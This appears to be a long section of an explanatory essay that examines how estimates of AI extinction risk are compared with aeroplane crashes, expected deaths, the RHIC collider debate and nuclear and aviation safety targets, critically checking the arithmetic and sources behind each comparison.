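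The car comparison is also misleading, because road deaths happen separately. If a million people each have a 1 percent chance of dying on the road, about 10,000 of them die and the rest survive. A 3 percent chance of extinction means a 97 percent chance that nobody dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone does. A driver can accept a 1 percent risk to herself without accepting a 1 percent chance that her children and everyone else will die with her. The aeroplane comparison is more accurate in this respect, since all the passengers live or die together.

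### One flight or many years

The aeroplane comparison would be much less frightening if it spread the risk over the same period as the AI estimate. Suppose a passenger flies once a week from now until 2100 and has a 3 percent chance of dying in a crash over that period. Each flight then has about a 1 in 126,000 chance of crashing. With 100,000 flights a day, there would be about four crashes every five days. That is far fewer than the 3,000 a day implied by a 3 percent risk per flight, though airlines would still lose most of their customers.

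If the danger comes mostly from one short transition, however, a single flight is the better comparison. The 2022 survey does not help in choosing between the two comparisons, since its extinction questions had no deadline. In 2023, AI Impacts added a version limited to the next 100 years.

### The cost of staying at home

Someone who refuses to board an aeroplane misses a holiday or a business meeting, but refusing AI might mean losing much more. Harari and colleagues concede that AI could help to defeat cancer and discover new drugs. Respondents to the 2022 survey gave, on average, a 24 percent chance to an "extremely good" long-run outcome and a 14 percent chance to an extremely bad one. Harris and Raskin told their audience about these engineers' fears without mentioning their hopes.

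The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this objection most forcefully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ageing and disease, which will kill almost everyone now alive unless medicine improves dramatically. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

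A simplified calculation shows how he can reach that conclusion. Suppose people can expect L more years of life without superintelligence and M more years if it goes well, and that a failure would kill them at once. Going ahead raises their expected years of life whenever the probability of disaster, P, satisfies:

P < 1 − L/M

For someone with 40 years left, a 3 percent risk is worth taking if success would add more than about 15 months. If success would let them live another 1,400 years, the risk could be as high as 97 percent. With benefits on that scale, a risk of a few percent hardly affects the decision. *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also finds that risks of a few percent could easily be "a rational gamble for humanity", though its estimates are very speculative.

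The calculation gives no weight to people who have not been born yet, and extinction would prevent all of them from living. It also treats more expected years as better even if the gamble would probably kill everybody. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom cautions that deciding which timeline is best overall would require considering other important factors. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

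Harari and colleagues answer that a "skyscraper of benefits" is worth nothing if the foundation collapses. That is true if the disaster happens, but it doesn't settle whether a 3 percent chance of collapse is worth taking for the sake of the other 97 percent. A better answer would be that a passenger who refuses one aircraft can take a later one. If ten years of safety research would cut the risk from 3 percent to 1 percent, waiting would mean losing ten years of benefits, including the lives that better medicine would have saved. Even a patient with a fatal illness may put off an operation if the surgeons are improving quickly. The disagreement then depends on how fast the risk would fall and how much would be lost with each year of delay, and the aeroplane comparison doesn't help us estimate either.

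The aeroplane comparison may even discourage people from asking about the cost. Homeland Security Newswire's September 2026 commentary *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that once human extinction is on one side of a calculation, almost any cost on the other side seems tolerable.

### What the engineers know

Aircraft engineers have crash records, test results and a well-established theory of flight, but AI researchers have none of these for superintelligence. In 2023 Sundin argued that the aeroplane in the comparison did not exist, even as a blueprint, so asking researchers about extinction was like asking the Wright brothers in 1903 about the dangers of a jumbo jet. His argument is somewhat weaker now that AI systems are far more autonomous and speed up AI research itself, as Axios notes, but nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

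A lack of records does not make the danger small. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. If engineers admitted that they couldn't calculate the chance of a crash, passengers would feel no safer, and most would get off the plane.

A passenger who hears "10 percent" from an aircraft engineer takes it for a measurement, but Axios explains that inside an AI laboratory the same figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Broad and Metz add that, unlike an airline scientist who assesses crash risks, many AI executives and researchers held such beliefs before the technology had shown what it could do. Those early beliefs may turn out to be right, but they cannot have come from inspecting the technology.

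Scientists can sometimes assess the risk of a disaster that has never happened. In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, worried that an explosion might set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. According to Homeland Security Newswire, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the atmosphere would dissipate it, and found that it could not. They had no earlier explosions to count, but they knew from physical theory what to calculate. AI researchers have no comparable theory for turning a survey answer into an engineering estimate.

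### Passengers who never bought a ticket

An air passenger, such as the letter writer in The Salt Lake Tribune, can turn down the ticket, but nobody can opt out of human extinction. This strengthens the case against going ahead, because most people object more to a risk that others impose on them than to one they choose. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), Véliz complains that technology companies make the decisions while other people carry most of the risk. She compares those people to the public in the 2008 financial crisis, when bankers gambled with other people's money. She also suspects that executives with fortunes and bunkers think they are safer than they are.

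The lack of consent cannot settle the matter by itself, however. Governments build roads and allow aircraft to fly over towns without asking every resident, although both will eventually kill somebody. A seriously ill person who hopes that AI will find a cure has not consented to a delay either. But because people cannot walk away from the risk as they could from a flight, an official faces a different question from "Would you board?" The official has to decide what risk a few companies may impose on the public, and what the public should get in return.

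### Other airlines

A passenger who stays at home avoids the crash whatever the other passengers do, but a company that stops building AI is still at risk, along with everyone else, if its rivals carry on. If a careful developer with a 3 percent chance of causing extinction withdraws and a careless one with a 5 percent chance takes its place, the withdrawal increases the risk. "Nobody would board" is therefore a weak argument for one company or country to stop alone.

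Safer aircraft could also lead to more flights. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that selfish developers who value their own survival can be expected to accept greater risks than would be good for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the total risk. Suppose a developer would deploy an AI system with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, but not one with a 20 percent chance. A technique that cuts the risk from 20 percent to 10 would then lead it to deploy, exposing people to a 10 percent risk when they had previously faced none from that developer.

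Harari and colleagues answer the fear of losing to China by arguing that releasing uncontrolled AI into society could be the reason the West loses. This argument gives a country some reason to be careful at home, but care at home does not protect it from an accident abroad. When Holt asked whether a chief executive could realistically pause, Harris agreed that it was unrealistic to ask a single company to do so. He compared what was needed to the treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground. In the aeroplane comparison, the equivalent is grounding every airline's aircraft, which passengers cannot do by refusing to board.

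## Converting a probability into expected deaths

The aeroplane comparison applies the chance of an AI catastrophe to a few hundred passengers, although the estimate is about everyone alive. Advocates can bring back the size of the loss by calculating expected deaths, the probability of an event (P) multiplied by the number of people it would kill (N):

expected deaths = P × N

A 3 percent chance of extinction in a world of about 8.3 billion people comes to 249 million expected deaths, about three-quarters of the population of the United States. If the risk is the same every year until 2100, that is about 3.4 million expected deaths a year. Presenting the risk this way makes it harder for an official to dismiss it because it probably won't happen.

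### What goes into the multiplication

The calculation is routine for dangers with a measurable frequency. In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) puts the risk from asteroids at 1,000 to 10,000 expected deaths a year, almost all of them from the largest and rarest impacts. Astronomers can estimate how often such impacts happen by tracking asteroids and studying past impacts on the Earth and Moon.

For AI, the probability is a degree of belief, and multiplying it by the world's population doesn't make it more reliable. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent gives 32 million expected deaths, while Hinton's 10 percent gives 830 million. These figures differ by the same factor as the probabilities, but they sound like counts of people.

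The probability also has to be a probability of death. The 10 percent median from AI Impacts includes disempowerment, so using it would give too high a total. An extinction estimate would give too low a total, because it leaves out disasters that kill only some of the population. The superforecasters put the chance of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 2.1 percent. Including those short of extinction would add at least 14 million expected deaths to the 32 million from extinction.

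In October 2026 the British mathematician Gowers applied the formula to a change in the risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. He means 0.1 percentage points, for example from 3 percent to 2.9 percent. Someone who read this as a 0.1 percent reduction of a 3 percent risk would get only 249,000 lives.

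The change in expected deaths from an action is more useful to an official than the total, since no single law would prevent all 250 million. But calculating that change also requires estimating how much the action would lower the probability, and there is even less evidence for that estimate than for the 3 percent. Gowers introduces it with an "if" and says he doesn't know how worried he ought to be.

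### The collider at Brookhaven

Physicists argued about this conversion long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek wrote a comment to calm fears that such a machine could create a black hole, but according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he seems to have raised a different fear, about strangelets. These are hypothetical particles of "strange matter", and a stable one with a negative charge might absorb the nuclei around it until it had consumed the Earth.

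The laboratory's *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that established physical laws "firmly excluded" this. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for a limit based on observation instead of the theory of such collisions. Nuclei travelling through space sometimes collide much as they would in RHIC. If those collisions produced dangerous strangelets, some would end up in the gas that forms stars and later destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and Dar and his co-authors assumed that strangelets could not be adding more than 50% to that rate.

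That assumption limits the chance of making a dangerous strangelet to less than 1 in 10^19 per collision. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, so the risk of destroying the Earth was at most 2 in a billion a year, or 1 in 50 million over the collider's planned ten-year life. The physicists called the limit "safe and stringent" and said RHIC could run safely for 500 million years.

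Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the ten-year limit by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that the collider would have received political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He also pointed out that the claim about 500 million years was wrong, because a limit of 2 in a billion a year would allow a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth over that time.

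The first version of the Brookhaven review had been more careless. It said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error", although this limit corresponds to 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent's criticism, the reviewers dropped the phrase and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. Their most cautious revised limit, 1 in 100,000, still corresponds to 60,000 expected deaths. De Rújula told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply such a limit by the world's population.

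Kent's figure of 120 expected deaths is an upper limit, and he did not offer it as a forecast, which would be absurd. The true risk could be anything below that limit, and Kent accepts that it is exactly zero if current physical theory is correct. He was challenging the use of such a limit as reassurance. He argued that anyone who says a limit alone proves an experiment safe should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were exactly at that limit.

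Unlike the collider figure, the 250 million for AI comes from somebody's best guess, which could be too low as well as too high, and no well-tested theory suggests that the true figure is zero. The collider case therefore supports multiplying the probability by the number of deaths, but it doesn't support the 3 percent estimate. It also shows why a reassuring calculation about AI would need to be very reliable. Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, calls even a one-in-a-million chance of error "alarmingly high" when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe.

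### Putting a price on expected deaths

Government economists convert expected deaths into money so that they can compare them with the cost of prevention. They use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to avoid one expected death.

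Richard Posner, an American federal judge, applied this method to the end of the world in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. For risks below one in a million, he cut the usual value of a life about a hundredfold, to $50,000, partly because people tend to ignore such small risks. Parson, who reviewed the book, finds none of Posner's reasons persuasive. Comparing Posner's totals also shows a strange result of the cut. The plague figure comes from a talk on the book that Reason magazine reported.

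| Disaster | Deaths counted | Value per life | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid that ends humanity | 6 billion, doubled to allow for future lives | $50,000 | $600 trillion |
| Smaller asteroid | 1.5 billion | $2 million | $3 quadrillion |
| Plague in the United States | 100 million | $7 million, plus $300 trillion for suffering | $1 quadrillion |

On these figures, killing everyone costs less than killing a quarter of humanity, or even 100 million Americans.

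Posner also used the $600 trillion to test whether RHIC was worth building. He assumed the collider had a net benefit of $400 million before counting any danger. With a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of destroying the Earth, the expected loss over ten years was about $500 million, which exceeded the benefit by $100 million. Parson shows that different assumptions easily change this result. The expected loss falls to $10 million with Dar and colleagues' limit on the probability, and to $10,000 with the lowest Brookhaven limit. With an ordinary value of life, the expected loss would be 40 to 100 times higher in each case. Parson thinks the exercise is useful because it makes people ask what the research is for, but doubts that it can settle the decision.

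A later calculation avoids the tiny probabilities. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates, including a 10 percent existential risk from AI over a century, to calculate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such an event in the next decade. That is around ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

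They then propose precautions that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that these would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They count only Americans and assume that a catastrophe would kill five in nine people, so the reduction saves 181,500 lives in expectation, compared with Gowers's eight million. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years cuts this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3 percent discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which they think more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

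The size of the reduction is again the weak point. Shulman and Thornley say the precautions could plausibly lower the probability of a catastrophe in the coming decade by at least 0.1 percentage points (1 in 1,000), but they do not derive that figure. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the spending, and most of the rest goes on pandemics, so the result is weak evidence of what the AI spending achieves. By their method, though, $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by only about 1 in 65,000. An official could reasonably believe it would lower the risk that much, but nobody could check afterwards.

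Other economists reach even larger sums. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the minister Andrew Leigh describes a model by the economist Charles Jones. Some versions of the model justify spending 1 percent of GDP each year to reduce existential risk from AI, and the main version justifies over 8 percent, even if people care nothing for future generations.

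All these treatments apply the value of a statistical life far beyond the choices it comes from. Economists infer it from choices such as taking a dangerous job for slightly higher pay, which show how people value small risks to themselves but not what they would pay to prevent the death of everyone they know. Barrett (2017), in *Value of Global Catastrophic Risk Information*, warns that the usual figures may be inappropriate for global catastrophes. Spending and expected deaths must also cover the same time span, as Posner (2006) notes in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, so an annual budget should be compared with the 3.4 million expected deaths a year, not the 250 million.

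### Psychic numbing

People respond weakly to very large death tolls, which psychologists call psychic numbing, so converting a probability into expected deaths may not make people take it as seriously as intended. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) tested in three experiments whether people value saving the same number of lives less when more lives are in danger.

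In the first study, 54 students compared aid programmes for Rwandan refugees with spending on roads or jobs at home. Each aid programme would save 4,500 people, in a camp of either 11,000 or 250,000. On a scale from −6 to +6, where positive scores favoured the refugees, programmes for the small camp averaged 0.45 and those for the large camp −0.20. When the researchers asked directly, 44 percent of the students said it was better to save the lives in the smaller camp, and 42 percent had no preference.

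The effect was larger in the second experiment, which had 162 students. A plane carrying water-purification equipment could keep about 1,500 people alive each day, whether the camp was small or large. The students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They chose to send the plane 93 percent of the time when the camp was small but only 59 percent when it was large. The analysis left out students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.

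In the third, 165 students decided how many lives a medical treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds set a higher number when the disease killed more people. Their median was 9,000 lives for a disease with 15,000 yearly deaths and 100,000 for one with 290,000. But when the same students saw three treatments side by side with the number of lives each would save, most ranked them by that number.

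Later researchers have found similar patterns. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* cites studies, including one by Bartels in 2006, in which people became less willing to help a fixed number of victims as the total in need rose. In some studies, compassion fell as the number of victims grew. One explanation, from a British Academy article, is that most deadly events kill few people, so people can remember many small death tolls to compare but hardly any large ones.

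Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also describe a study in which the perceived size of a war grew roughly as the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32. At that rate, 250 million deaths would feel only about four times as large as 2.5 million. When people saw the same losses expressed as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, so their reactions were almost proportional to the numbers.

Converting the 3.4 million a year into 9,400 a day makes it even easier to mistake an average for a count, because nobody is dying each day of a possible extinction. The war study gives advocates some reason to think the daily figure would work, but people do die on most days of a war. The third refugee-era experiment suggests a more honest option, which is to compare policies by the expected lives each would save, without emphasizing the 8.3 billion.

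These experiments asked students about imaginary aid budgets in which the lives at stake were mostly certain, and none involved extinction or expected deaths. They still show that replacing "3 percent" with "250 million" may have less effect than one would expect from the size of the number.

### When the likeliest death toll is zero

The calculation allows for only two outcomes, no deaths or 8.3 billion, so the expected 250 million deaths is not a possible outcome. Readers can easily miss this. After reading Posner, for example, a writer for The Harvard Crimson described losing sleep over the "600 innocent souls" whom a strangelet would swallow in the next decade. Gary Feldman, a Harvard physicist, told the newspaper that risk-benefit analysis is useful only when the risk is not zero.

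Expected deaths work well for road accidents, which are so numerous that the actual toll comes close to the average, but extinction can happen only once. Kent accepts that the most likely result of a small risk is no deaths, but argues that the expected number is still a fair measure of how bad the risk is. He relies on two principles from risk analysis: a gamble with lives is at least as bad as losing the expected number for certain, and losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. Under these principles, a 3 percent chance of killing 8.3 billion people is at least as bad as killing 249 million for certain.

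Some people would reject that. They might choose the gamble over the certain loss because it would probably spare everyone. The war study also suggests a preference for the gamble. With an exponent of 0.32, extinction would feel only about three times as bad as 250 million deaths, so a 3 percent chance of it would seem about a tenth as bad as the certain loss. However, that describes how people react, and Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues regard the reaction as a failing. A government that followed it would value each person less the more people were in danger.

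Kent's principles seem the better guide for public policy, but even under them, 250 million deaths is an average and not a prediction. A speaker can avoid the confusion by giving both the 3 percent chance that everyone dies and the average of 250 million deaths that it implies.

### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can make up for any small probability, this method seems to justify acting on any risk, however unlikely. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a story called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion trillion lives in return. You think there is only a one in a quadrillion chance that this is true, but the expected number of lives saved is still a billion, so by this method you should hand over the wallet. If you hesitate, the stranger can promise to save more lives, and a government that reasoned this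 way would likewise give its budget to whoever described the largest disaster.

The 3 percent example is quite different from this. Its probability is a few percent, and the number of deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so nobody can make up for a weak case by inflating the stakes. Kent cites an estimate of 1 in 100 million a year for a 10-kilometre asteroid striking the Earth, which he thinks is the greatest natural extinction risk that anyone can estimate reasonably well. The constant yearly risk in the AI example is about 41,000 times as high. Someone who thinks the 3 percent is badly wrong is objecting to the estimate itself.

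The problem can return when advocates ask for money, because the effect of any one project is much smaller than the total risk. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves about eight lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, that would justify spending $58 million. Almost any applicant could claim an effect that small, and no reviewer could disprove it. So a 3 percent risk justifies looking hard for ways to reduce it, but doesn't show that a particular proposal would reduce it.

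Kent considers the related complaint that strict limits on catastrophic risk are "impossibly Utopian" and would halt many human activities. He replies that regulators already use limits of one in a million in some fields, and that research can often reduce a particular risk much further. If a policy proved impossible to apply consistently, governments could revise it then.

### Losing everyone at once

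A 3 percent chance of extinction and a 30 percent chance of losing a tenth of humanity both come to 249 million expected deaths. But only the second disaster would leave people who could rebuild, about 7.5 billion of them. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh says that an ordinary disaster is a loss followed by recovery, while extinction removes all the wellbeing that would have followed. Kent adds that extinction would erase nearly all record of human culture.

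Expected deaths therefore probably understate the case against extinction. How much they understate it depends on whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die, a question Kent asks his readers. The number of deaths is nearly the same, so anyone who thinks extinction would be far worse must care about something besides the people killed, such as the survival of a culture or the lives of later generations.

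### Counting people not yet born

Posner allowed for future lives by doubling the number of deaths, but other assumptions give far larger totals. Kent supposes that 10 billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, each for about a century. That makes 10^17 future lives, or 10 million times the population at any one time. A 3 percent chance of losing them equals 3 quadrillion expected lives lost, and the 250 million expected deaths among people alive today hardly affect the total.

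Philosophers disagree about whether to count the future lives that extinction would prevent. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, preventing a good life from beginning is a loss. On a person-affecting view, extinction harms the people it kills but not the people who are never born. Kent would count future lives equally with present ones, though he admits it is hard to say who bears the loss.

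Discounting the future, as economists usually do, offers no easy compromise. Leigh points out that at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one life today is worth more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now. Without discounting, Pascal's mugging becomes a problem again, because if 10^17 lives are at stake, lowering the risk by one in a quadrillion saves 100 of them in expectation.

Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments should not base their catastrophe policy on this argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, and most voters would not accept those sacrifices. They think the interests of the present generation already justify much higher spending on prevention. By their method, 80 percent of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people who were alive in 2025.

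## Comparison with nuclear and aviation safety targets

Nuclear and aviation regulators have had to decide how much risk to accept in their industries, and advocates of AI regulation compare AI risk with those limits. They take a safety target, the highest accident rate that a regulator or designer accepts for a technology, and calculate how many times larger the AI risk is. An official who would round a 3 percent chance of extinction by 2100 down to zero may take more notice on hearing that it is thousands of times the accepted risk of a nuclear meltdown. Most targets are yearly, so the comparison converts the 3 percent to a yearly risk of 0.041 percent, or 1 in 2,430.

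### The American nuclear goals

The best-known nuclear figure is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) for core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set no figure for core damage when it published its safety goals in 1986. According to NRC (1997), one commissioner implied 1 in 10,000 in his separate views, and the agency's advisory committee proposed it the next year as a subsidiary objective. The committee later asked for it to become a fundamental goal, and the commissioners refused. An NRC policy paper also says the safety goals are meant to give general guidance, "not to make specific licensing decisions". *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) therefore overstates the figure's legal force when it says the United States requires reactors to stay below this rate.

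The fundamental goals limit the risk to people who live near a plant. Nuclear accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to their existing risk of accidental death, and a similar goal covers cancer. Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit for accidental death is about 5 in 10 million a year. The NRC held two public workshops in 1981 and four public meetings in 1982, then spent two years evaluating the goals.

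The agency also considered a limit of 1 in a million per reactor-year for a large release of radioactive material. NRC staff found this limit stricter than the health goals, and the agency later used a measure of large early releases instead.

Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency have suggested a core damage target of 1 in 100,000 a year for new plants. Designers of newer reactors claim much lower rates. Westinghouse calculates about 1 in 2 million for its AP1000 reactor, and GE Hitachi claims less than 1 in 10 million for its ESBWR design. Neither company needed a figure that low to meet the NRC's goal.

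In 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, a licensing rule for advanced reactors, which it says will give designers more flexibility. Applicants propose their own risk measures and objectives and then show that their design protects the public, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) by the law firm K&L Gates. The agency changed its proposal on health objectives before the final version, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. The final rule refers to those objectives but does not write them into law. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises the rule for never defining "safe enough". Anyone who cites a level of risk that nuclear regulators accept therefore needs to specify which figure they mean and whether it is legally binding.

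### How engineers calculate very low rates

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to check whether a reactor meets the goal, because nobody can watch one for 10,000 years. The method breaks an accident into events they can estimate separately. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once every 20 years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start 2 percent of the time. If the generators fail independently, both will fail 0.04 percent of the time. The chance of losing all power is then 0.05 × 0.0004, or 1 in 50,000 a year. A full assessment adds up the probabilities of a very large number of such sequences.

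Aviation regulators based their safety targets on the accident record. According to American and European guidance, airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. The regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave a limit of 1 in 10 million per flight hour for all such failures together. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing the limit equally among these gave the well-known figure of 1 in a billion per flight hour for each. A manufacturer must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

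The 1 in 10 million limit excludes accidents caused by pilots, weather and other things outside the aircraft's systems, although people often describe it as a limit for the whole aircraft. Engels and colleagues cite an aviation fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour, which they take from a Federal Aviation Administration progress report. That is 100 times looser than the limit for all system failures, and close to the fatal accident rate of private and other small aircraft in the United States.

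Manufacturers cannot fly enough hours to confirm the lowest of these rates. If the world's 100,000 daily flights last two hours on average, all airlines combined would take about 14 years to fly a billion hours. The figure for a new aircraft is therefore also calculated, but engineers can test the parts and check many of the assumptions.

### British limits on individual risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets limits on a person's risk of death rather than a machine's risk of failure. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than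 they are worth.

The regulator has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers it intolerable for an industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. In the 3 percent example, the yearly chance of everyone dying is about twice that limit.

### Russell's multiple

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, makes the best-known version of this comparison. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, a December 2025 interview with Whitworth, he argues that if people accept a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous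 to allow".

Russell's figures imply an AI risk of 0.1 percent a year, though he does not state his estimate. Multiplying 1 in 100 million by 100,000 gives that figure, and so does multiplying 1 in a billion by a million. Over a century, 0.1 percent a year adds up to about 10 percent, so he seems to have started with the familiar 10 percent and spread it over 100 years. If he had used Hinton's 10 percent within a decade, both multiples would have been about ten times larger.

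Russell gave different figures at a conference in Munich, which Koch reports in *Germansplaining*. He put the accepted meltdown risk at 1 in a million a year and the acceptable extinction risk at 1 in 100 million, "like an asteroid". Some chief executives put the actual extinction risk at about 1 in 10, so AI was too dangerous by a factor of 10 million. But this factor compares a yearly limit with an estimate that does not appear to be yearly. It is correct only if the executives meant 10 percent every year, and if they meant 10 percent over a century, the factor is about 100,000.

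The starting figure also matters a great deal. A 1 in 10 million chance of a meltdown is close to what designers claim for the best new reactors, but it is 1,000 times stricter than the American core damage goal. If Russell had started from that goal and kept the rest of his argument, the acceptable extinction risk would have been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. AI would then be 100 to 1,000 times too dangerous, rather than "a million times". Most officials would still find that alarming.

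Russell also gives no calculation for getting from his limit for a meltdown to his limit for extinction. He told Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, that the Chernobyl accident killed around 4,000 people. Extinction would kill about two million times as many. If the acceptable probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, his 1 in 10 million a year for a meltdown would become about 1 in 20 trillion a year for extinction, which is stricter than the limit he proposes.

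A better reason for the limit of 1 in 100 million is that it matches the estimate Kent cites for a 10-kilometre asteroid striking the Earth, a risk no government can simply choose to avoid. An AI industry that met the limit would add no more than that natural risk. This argument doesn't depend on the right figure for a meltdown. Someone could still object that the limit lets AI double a natural risk of extinction, while the NRC wants reactors to add only 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death.

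### The 3 percent example against each target

The multiple for a single AI estimate can be anything from one-half to several hundred thousand, depending on the target.

| Target | Limit | The 3 percent example as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, all system failures | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | 0.5 |
| British limit, accident killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 2 |
| British limit, risk to a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 4 |
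| American core damage goal | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 4 |
| Aircraft, each catastrophic failure condition | 1 in a billion per flight hour | 47 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million a year | 410 |
| American goal for accidental deaths near a plant | 5 in 10 million a year | 820 |
| Russell's meltdown figure | 1 in 10 million a year | 4,100 |
| Russell's looser limit for extinction | 1 in 100 million a year | 41,000 |
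| Russell's stricter limit for extinction | 1 in a billion a year | 410,000 |

Comparing risks per hour can mislead, because people are exposed to the AI risk during every hour of the year and hardly anyone spends more than a small part of the year in the air. An AI company could use the first row to claim that its industry is safer than an airliner, since a yearly risk of 0.041 percent is about 1 in 21 million per hour, or about half the limit for all of an aircraft's system failures. But someone who flies 50 hours a year in an aircraft exactly at the limit has a 1 in 200,000 yearly chance of dying because its systems fail, and the AI risk in the example is about 80 times that.

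Comparison with the core damage goal also makes the AI risk look too small, because core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone. About half the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted in 1979, and nobody is known to have died from it. But the goal applies to each reactor separately, while the 3 percent covers every AI system in the world. If each of the more than 400 reactors operating worldwide only just met the goal, there would be a core damage accident somewhere about every 25 years. A regulator that wanted to limit the total AI risk would have to divide the limit among developers, much as aviation regulators divided theirs among failure conditions.

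The fairest comparisons are with the British limit for the public and the American goal for accidental deaths, because both concern one person's chance of dying in a year. In the 3 percent example, each person's annual risk is about four times the British limit and 820 times the American goal. These multiples are a cautious minimum because they leave out the additional loss if everyone dies at once. They also assume that the risk is constant from year to year. If the whole 3 percent falls within five years, the multiples are about 15 times higher during those years.

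The result depends heavily on the estimate. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent, spread over the same 74 years, gives about 1 in 19,000 a year, which is roughly half the British limit but about 100 times the American goal. Hinton's 10 percent within a decade gives an annual risk about 105 times the British limit. An official therefore has to decide which estimate to believe before judging whether the risk from AI exceeds that limit.

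### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-wrote *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, wants AI companies themselves to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI, which he calls the "Compton constant". In PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he argues that it is "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He hopes that if several companies agreed on a method and published their results, this would create political pressure to act on them.

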